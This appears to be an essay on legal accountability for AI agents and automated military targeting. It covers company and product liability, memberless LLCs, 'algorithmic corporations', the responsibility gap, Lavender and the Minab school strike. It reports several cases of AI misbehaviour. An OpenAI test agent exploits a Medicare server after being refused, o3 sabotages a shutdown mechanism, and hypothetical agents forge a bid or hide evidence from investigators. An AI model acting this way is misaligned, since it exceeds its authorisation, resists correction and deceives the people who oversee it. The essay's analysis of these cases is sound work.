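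The closest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price during a malfunction. Singapore's highest court judged the seller's knowledge by what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, since the programmer chose them. It is harder to apply to the bicycle shop, because the founder didn't write the model she rents and the model's developer has never heard of the supplier.

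In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people who use AI to objective standards of conduct, which would avoid the problem of looking for intentions. Some laws already work this way. Australia forbids misleading conduct in trade whether or not anyone meant to mislead, and in 2022 a court there fined the travel site Trivago A$44.7 million, partly over how its algorithm ranked hotel offers. Under the Australian rule, the supplier would have a strong case. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a government review found the country's consumer law broadly fit for AI goods and services.

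An objective standard doesn't help if the forbidden act requires two minds to agree. Cartel law generally requires an agreement, so it may not cover the self-taught pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh describe.

The supplier could also seek compensation from the shop's director. But a director owes her duties to the company, not to its suppliers. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders who sue over poor oversight must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to monitor the business or ignored clear warnings. Here the director is the only shareholder, so she would have to sue herself, unless the company went bankrupt and a trustee sued on its behalf. In a larger firm, the board could cite regular progress reports as evidence of monitoring. If the agents write those reports, as they did at Evan Ratliff's start-up, the board could meet its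 duty without knowing what the company is doing.

Product liability, the last route, could reach the agent's developer. It usually covers injuries and damaged property, not lost income, so it wouldn't help the supplier. It would help if the agent had instead bought batteries with a forged safety certificate and one of them had burned down a customer's flat.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers responsible for defects caused by updates they control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The customer could sue the battery's manufacturer, or the shop if it imported the battery into the EU, whatever information the agent had. Suing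 the agent's developer would be harder, because she would have to show that a defect in the agent caused the fire. Companies cannot claim compensation under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a second law to make ordinary negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Even if the supplier wins, it may not collect $160,000. The shop rents its software and warehouse and might have $10,000 in the bank. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A court can make them pay more, for example if they mixed the company's money with their own or gave it far too little capital, but the supplier would have to argue that separately.

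### The Medicare breach

A real case from 2026 was simpler in one respect, because the agent's owner confessed. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the Australian government later released, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

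OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company notified Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

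Several bodies investigated, but none was a court or a prosecutor. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's department also ran a rapid review with five other bodies, including Services Australia, whose systems had failed to notice the intrusion. The government published the review's 18 recommendations in November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The federal police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

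OpenAI has faced mostly political consequences for this breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, and the company apologised, but it is not expected to be punished. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing in October that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and that both would welcome a legal duty to report them.

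HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, while an Associated Press report relayed by Arab48 (2026) says it is unclear whether it did. The difficulty is probably intent. Australia's Criminal Code punishes a person who intentionally causes access to restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The website had repeatedly refused the agent, so a human in its place could hardly have claimed not to know that the access was unauthorised. But OpenAI maintains that its models did things the company never intended. A court can, however, attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking, and a prosecutor could have tried that argument.

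The Australian government now plans an AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia already has one for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors needn't show that any director knew. A similar offence would suit AI agents well, but it would have to name the forbidden result, such as unauthorised access to a computer, because the bribery offence requires a crime by the associate and software can't commit crimes.

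Australia also does not yet require companies to report rogue AI. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to do so immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider such a rule. The lack of a rule matters even though the breach did little harm. Australia learned of the breach because people at OpenAI looked for misbehaviour and then disclosed it, and a company with few people might do neither.

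### Companies without members

OpenAI has a chief executive whom a prime minister can call, but in the United States it may be possible to create a company with no people in it. Shawn Bayern explains how in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American type of firm whose owners are called "members". A founder sets one up, gives it some money, and writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. She then resigns as its only member. The program is still not a legal person, but it controls the LLC, which is one, and through the LLC it can own property, sign contracts and sue.

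Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that in some of them the operating agreement can override this rule. Where it can't, the founder could create two LLCs that own each other, so that neither is ever without a member. Critics such as Matthew Scherer reply that legislators never meant to allow this and that courts would not accept it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answers that courts have no good reason to ignore what a statute permits just because the result is strange. Scherer may well be right that a judge would reject the arrangement if an injured victim were in the courtroom, but a memberless company could trade for years before anyone took it to court.

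In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warns that such companies would be mainly useful for crime, because nobody can imprison a program, and argues for banning them. A ban would be hard to enforce, since states and countries compete for registration fees and a company needs only one lenient place to register. It can also be hard to find out who owns an American company. Delaware doesn't ask for the owners' names when someone registers an LLC, and since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their real owners. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell that an LLC had no members.

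Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. These laws would prevent a judge from making the bicycle shop's agent a defendant in its own right. They probably wouldn't prevent Bayern's arrangement, where the legal person is the LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to preventing that, because it would also forbid AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, let certain organisations register even if an algorithm makes their decisions.

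Software could also end up with neither an owner nor a company. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly suggests that if agents created other agents without being told to, nobody would own the new ones.

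Fagan thinks ordinary property law can assign the software an owner. If someone can trace the software to its creator, the creator should own it under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what grows out of it. The same doctrine would give untraceable software to whoever has exclusive use of the server it runs on. If untraceable software runs on a large cloud provider's machines, it should go to the first person who gains access and takes control, much as a finder can keep abandoned property. The government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing software that would otherwise not be worth the effort.

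These rules would work best for software that makes money, such as the newsletter. They would be less helpful to someone the software has already harmed. If the new owner took on the software's debts, nobody would want to claim an agent that owed $160,000. If the debts didn't transfer, the victim would still have nobody to sue. A bounty could at least get a harmful agent under control.

### Which AI did it?

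In the examples so far, the victim knew which software was to blame. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that identifying it will often be the hardest part. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent had made 20 copies of itself to negotiate with different suppliers. One copy asked another company's research agent about prices, and that agent supplied the false bid. By the time the supplier complains, the copies no longer exist and the developer has updated the model they ran on.

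The number of agents is unclear. The copies could count as one agent because they began identical, or as 20 because each had its own instructions and memory. The research agent might run on the same model and still work for someone else. After an update, the shop's agent may keep its name but behave differently, so punishing or retraining it might not affect whatever caused the lie. Nobody can yet settle such questions by looking inside the model.

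Arbel and colleagues think two kinds of identity are necessary. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence. They compare AI agents to shop workers. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have stopped it. The penalty also has to fall on the right agent. If one of two identical twins always took the blame for both, the other would have no reason to behave.

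Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

- The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are.
- An AI manager receives a secret digital key, and whatever anyone does with the key counts as the company's act.
- The manager can issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100.
- Anyone who deals with the company can check these permissions against a public register within a fraction of a second.
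- Each action leaves a signed record that investigators can trace back to the owners.

The company could not defend itself by saying that an AI had exceeded its authority. If one of the bicycle shop's copies had signed the false bid, the shop would be liable, however many other agents had helped. Owners would have limited liability, but courts could still make them pay if they had done wrong themselves or had given the company too little capital.

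The A-corp deals with thick identity indirectly. Since an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to protect their company's assets and to share control only with AIs that have similar goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their assets and fail. The surviving companies would each behave more or less like a single agent, which fines could deter even if nobody understood the AIs inside it.

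The first half of this proposal is much better supported than the second. Websites and banks already use digital keys and limited permissions, and a signed record would help a court whatever goals AIs turn out to have. Whether fines would deter an AI depends on how it reacts to the threat of losing something. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers warned models that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Models can evidently respond to threats, but an AI facing a fine might hide the evidence instead of obeying the law. If victims rarely notice small frauds, it might also learn that these are profitable.

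*How to Count AIs* also considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by giving AIs control of more of the economy. It replies that the wealth will go somewhere in any case, and that voters could tax registered companies or exclude them from critical industries. This reply is reasonable as long as voters keep control of the government.

### Five possible rules

**Human directors.** Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director per company, but an American LLC needs no board. Extending the rule to LLCs would outlaw Bayern's memberless company and give courts someone to question or ban. It would do little to prevent harm if the director didn't understand the business. In the 1990s, residents of the small Channel island of Sark held thousands of directorships, many in companies they knew almost nothing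 about. A human director would be more useful if the law also required her to be able to read the agents' records and stop the agents.

Under **strict liability for the deployer**, a company that uses an AI agent pays for the harm the agent causes, whatever anyone knew and however careful they were. The bicycle supplier would have to prove only the false message and its own loss. The shop would also bear the cost of its decision to automate. But the shop couldn't repair a faulty model, so it should be able to recover some of the money from the developer. A large developer might refuse this in its standard contract unless the law required it.

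Strict liability does not help much against a company with little money. Suppose an AI-run company has $10,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. A monitoring system that costs $2,000 a year would halve that chance. This would prevent an average of $5,000 of harm a year, so the system is worth buying. But the owner can lose at most $10,000, so the system would save her an average of only $50 a year.

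| Rule, on top of strict liability | Owner's average yearly cost of accidents | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does she pay $2,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $50 | No |
| Minimum capital of $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | No |
| Minimum capital of $500,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fair price | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes, if the insurer lowers her premium |

A high minimum capital requirement would make the owner careful, but it would favour large companies, because few small businesses have $500,000 to spare. The money might also be gone before anyone made a claim, unless the company had to keep it in a separate account.

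**Compulsory insurance.** Drivers in most countries must have insurance, so victims can collect even if the driver owns nothing. Insurance costs a small company far less than holding the same amount of capital, and the insurer has its own reasons to demand monitoring. But insurers have few past claims from which to price the risk. Companies that share a model could also all claim at once, a risk insurers especially dislike. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Policies also tend to exclude deliberate fraud, and an insurer might argue that this includes an agent's invented bid. Lawmakers would have to specify which harms the insurance must cover, and might need to set up a public fund for the largest ones.

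**Registration of agents.** Registration would help most when a victim doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. The bicycle supplier knew, so it would have gained little. The need for registration is growing, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). A company can control its own agents and agree on rules with known partners, but on the open internet its agents encounter unknown agents that nobody governs. The report also identifies a lack of standards for agent identity. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because criminals prefer anonymity and accident victims never chose to deal with the agent. They would require businesses to check the credentials of the agents they deal with, possibly starting with risky fields such as finance and health care.

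Under such a system, if OpenAI had attached a credential to all of the agent's internet traffic, Services Australia could have traced the Medicare breach, but only after noticing it. The system might not have stopped the breach, since the agent had already ignored the website's refusals.

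## Who is answerable when an automated force kills unlawfully?

A state is answerable under international law for what its armed forces do, and its commanders can sometimes be guilty of a crime. But states rarely accept responsibility, and prosecutors can seldom prove that anyone intended an unlawful killing. Philosophers have mostly worried about weapons that choose their own targets, but in the best-known cases so far, people approved the targets with little time or information to judge them.

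### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

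Blame is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer gave it a sound way of learning, but the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias didn't expect society to give up such machines, so he expected this gap in responsibility to widen.

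*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies this problem to war. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so not through a malfunction or a misreading of the scene, but perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

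The programmer deserves blame if she was careless. But if she warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it used the weapon. An autonomous system can also, by design, make choices that its programmer didn't predict. Sparrow compares blaming her for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

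The commander also knew that sending the weapon was risky. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts this for merely inaccurate weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish an officer for a choice that the officer's orders did not determine.

That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks nobody can punish. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people take seriously, and destroying a drone doesn't do that. If a machine could suffer in that way, we would have to care about its death as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

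Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to take full blame. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because either nobody would answer for the victims or an officer would take the blame unfairly.

### Replies to Sparrow

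Most replies defend holding commanders responsible. A farmer who lets a dangerous bull into a playground is to blame for the attack, even though he doesn't choose which child it attacks. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for a robot's actions. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because that person would have volunteered.

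The commander's choice is often enough to establish who is answerable. For example, the Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia after operators sent it to a petrol station in a city, and investigators can question that decision even if the drone chose its final target itself. Sparrow's problem arises only if an officer had good reason to trust a weapon and it then did something nobody expected. Even then, the next officer to use that type of weapon would know the danger.

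Other critics point out that a state is responsible for violations by its forces even if it can't identify a guilty individual. The victims' families could get compensation this way, but Sparrow thinks they are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Wars fought by people have responsibility gaps too. *Mistakes in War*, a law article about how the American military assesses civilian casualties, discusses a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon admitted a "tragic mistake" and disciplined nobody. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. The comparison therefore helps defenders of autonomous weapons only if such weapons would produce no more cases with nobody to blame than soldiers do.

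### What the law requires

The law of war has three main rules about attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm.

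Suppose an enemy headquarters stands beside a clinic. Distinction allows an attack on the headquarters but not on the clinic. Proportionality may rule out a bomb large enough to destroy both. Precaution requires the attacker to check that the headquarters is still there, and perhaps to wait until the clinic closes for the night. These duties apply to the people who plan and order an attack, even if a machine carries it out.

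Breaking one of these rules is not always a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer whose drone hits a school can usually say he meant it to hit something else, and that defence is stronger when the machine's error was surprising. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which is easier to prove but still requires that the officer knew about a serious risk and took it anyway.

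Suppose a targeting system is wrong 5% of the time. An officer who approves one strike can truthfully say she was 95% sure it was lawful. A general who approves 1,000 such strikes can expect about 50 to hit the wrong people, though he can't tell which. The law is unclear on whether such statistical knowledge is enough to convict him, but it is a good reason to investigate him before the officer.

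Commanders can also be liable for crimes that they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a prosecutor must show that:

- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime
- the commander knew about it, or should have known
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have the offenders punished

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about, which is a much lower standard than intent. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and neither a weapon nor a company's AI agent can commit one. Lawmakers could solve this by treating a machine's act as if a soldier had done it, though the commander would then be liable only if he should have seen the danger.

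### Approving without checking

Sparrow expected that requiring a person to approve each attack would close the gap in responsibility only for a while, because battles would become too fast for human approval. He also noticed that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may not really be deciding, even if she pulls the trigger.

People also tend to trust and follow what a computer tells them, which psychologists call automation bias. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may go further and treat an AI system as an agent that can bear responsibility in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that automation bias and short deadlines lead supervisors to rubber-stamp a system's decisions. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That may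 be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but not to find out whether a building is a school.

The person who approved the attack may then take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

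In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, who was not watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that depended on her constant attention.

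### Lavender

The best-known account of hasty approvals in war is Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each suspect before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though a sample had shown that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

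At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to check every target independently. The 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the error rate are allegations from insiders. They are credible because several officers gave similar accounts, but no court or outside investigator has tested them. Shoker and Dorsey repeat the first two figures in *Testing the Limits*, but this does not corroborate them. No one outside the military knows which deaths followed from a Lavender recommendation.

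### A thousand targets a day in Iran

There is less doubt that the United States used AI for targeting in Iran in 2026, because its armed forces announced it. According to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, they used AI to compile and sort targets, reportedly with the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits these systems with about 1,000 targets a day. They also give a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or only about 340 a day. The higher figure may describe the opening of the war, or the number of targets that the software produced. Either rate leaves little time to review each target:

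| Targets per day | One review team working around the clock | Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts | One reviewer on an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 9.6 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 340 | 4.2 minutes | 28 minutes | 85 seconds |

These figures are illustrations, since the military has not published how many people reviewed targets. Analysts had also prepared many of the targets long before the war, so a quick final check may be enough if their work is still correct. If it isn't, the final check is the last chance to catch the error. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day would take 125 reviewers working eight-hour days, which the Pentagon could afford.

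The intelligence on a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was badly out of date. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school there and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous officials. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show a wall between the two by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings at the school by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

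The officials told Bloomberg that planners fed this record into Maven, and that the site became a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

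CNN's sources put more blame on senior officers. They said the targeting system did carry warnings about outdated records, but commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports from the same investigation that analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites such as the school until later.

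The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the school. With 1,000 targets, the remaining specialist would have had 29 seconds for each.

The strike, the outdated record and the physical changes to the site are well established. Claims of ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has confirmed neither. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal inquiry blamed human error and denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. United Nations investigators instead say the United States acted on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

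Nobody has shown that AI misidentified the school. The software's most likely contribution was to speed an old human error through the process before anyone could correct it. If so, Minab is not a responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes, because people made every important decision. But many people were involved, and each can blame someone else.

### Was Minab a war crime?

Lawyers broadly agree that the US strike on the Minab school was unlawful, but disagree about whether it was a war crime. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians, but that it would be the war crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians with the required knowledge. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that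 gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It says the failures here were so obvious that planners would struggle to deny at least accepting the risk.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran similarly found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission argued that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding isn't binding. The US State Department rejected the finding, saying it gave the report no credibility (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

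An easier route is Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes neglect of duty, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) calls this the more realistic way to hold individuals to account. It could also create a moral crumple zone, with the blame falling on a junior analyst because the neglected duty would be easiest to identify in that job. If CNN's sources are right, the officers who set the warnings aside are more to blame.

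### What has happened since

By early December 2026, the Pentagon had announced no court-martial and no compensation over the Minab school strike. It began a full investigation in March, and officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg learned that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House and Senate have each drafted provisions to force its release. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) says the Pentagon conceded responsibility, but later reporting contradicts this. A preliminary internal finding leaked in March, and the government has still not publicly accepted that finding.

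Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of Iranian state media by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These cases will probably fail because courts usually give foreign states immunity for what their forces do in war, and American law excludes most claims that arise from combat. Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction. That would also expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity.

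Israel has announced no prosecution over a strike that Lavender recommended. The ICC issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister in November 2024, but its public summary of the warrants dealt mainly with the denial of food and other essentials and did not mention AI.

Earlier American mistakes usually led to minor penalties at most. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, reasoning that they had not known they were attacking a hospital. It paid families about $6,000 for each death. Although AI gives everyone involved something else to blame, it can't be the only reason the response to Minab was weak.

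### Possible remedies

Armed forces could log what the software recommended, which warnings it displayed, who approved the strike and how long that person spent on it. For Minab, the log could show whether commanders saw a warning about the school. It could also protect a junior reviewer by showing that her superiors had given her 86 seconds. Logging is cheap and hard to object to, provided that the records stay secure. But an army could withhold a log just as it can withhold a report, so a court or a parliamentary committee would need the right to read it. Records from small attack drones are harder to preserve because the drones destroy them on impact unless they transmit them first, which jamming may prevent.

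Testing before deployment could prevent some of the deaths. Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove that a targeting system can be used lawfully, and should test the software together with its data and operators, at the speed they will work. For example, testers could hide 20 schools and clinics in a list of 1,000 military sites and count how many the reviewers catch in the time the war plan allows. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that checks old intelligence for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly found some. A good test might have revealed the need for this function earlier.

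Tests can't cover every battlefield. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do worse on images of Russia or Germany. But testing helps assign blame, since an officer who used a system outside the conditions in which it had passed tests could hardly call its errors unforeseeable. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence could help design such tests, but it shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

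Giving each system one named officer who answers for its use would make Champagne and Tonkens's idea part of military procedure, and nobody could then blame the software or a colleague. The officer would have to be senior enough to refuse. Before Minab, the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for checking targets. A colonel who had to sign for the results but couldn't slow the campaign would be another moral crumple zone.

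The penalty should also fit the officer's fault. Imprisoning an officer for an error that no reasonable person could have foreseen would be unjust, as Sparrow says. Removing the officer from command would be much less unjust. Navies often relieve a captain whose ship runs aground, even if someone else was steering.

State liability without fault would require a government to compensate the victims of its automated systems even if nobody had been careless. States already owe compensation when they break the law of war, but a reasonable mistake may not break it. Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. It is reasonable for the state to pay because it chose to use the machines and the victims had no say.

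An earlier case between the United States and Iran is a partial precedent. In 1988 the *USS Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 treaty that the United States has since ended, so it would struggle to bring a similar case over Minab. Governments are unlikely to voluntarily accept stricter rules that apply mainly to their own wars.

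The amount paid also matters. At the Kunduz rate, 150 deaths would cost $900,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. The *Vincennes* settlement paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, so 150 deaths at those rates would cost at least $22.5 million. Only the *Vincennes* rates would give a government much financial reason to hire more reviewers, and even those payments would be small next to the cost of a war. Payment without any finding of fault would let a government settle with the families while keeping its investigation secret, so a liability law should also require the government to publish what went wrong.

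## What could keep the gains of automated companies widely shared?

Taxes on capital and public stakes in AI companies could spread the income from automation widely, at least in the countries that host those companies. Spreading power would be much harder, because under most proposals a government would collect the money and pay it out, and people who live on such payments can't put pressure on the government by withholding their work. By early December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had enacted none of the large proposals.

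### Taxing capital and AI

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) argues that automation can worsen governments' finances even while the economy grows, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60% of all income, its revenue is 24% of output. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, revenue would fall to about 22% of output. But output would be almost a third larger, so the government would collect about a fifth more money than without AI. It could easily pay for today's public services, but not for services that grew as fast as the economy.

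One option is to tax capital more. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many policies and conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only those that target capital income or ownership would reduce inequality for long.

Such taxes may discourage investment, and owners can move away to avoid them. Rich people don't seem to move much. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites research in which each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. Companies can shift their profits more easily, for example by selling patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven. To limit this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it.

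Other proposals would tax the use of AI. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge on each one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model usage. The critic Dave Friedman, as summarised by Wossnig, points out that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. If a government charged $1 on tokens that cost $10, and their price then fell to 5 cents, the tax rate would rise from 10% to 2,000%. Companies could also change how they count tokens. A levy on revenue avoids both problems, but a company that runs its own models for its own work would pay nothing because it sells no tokens.

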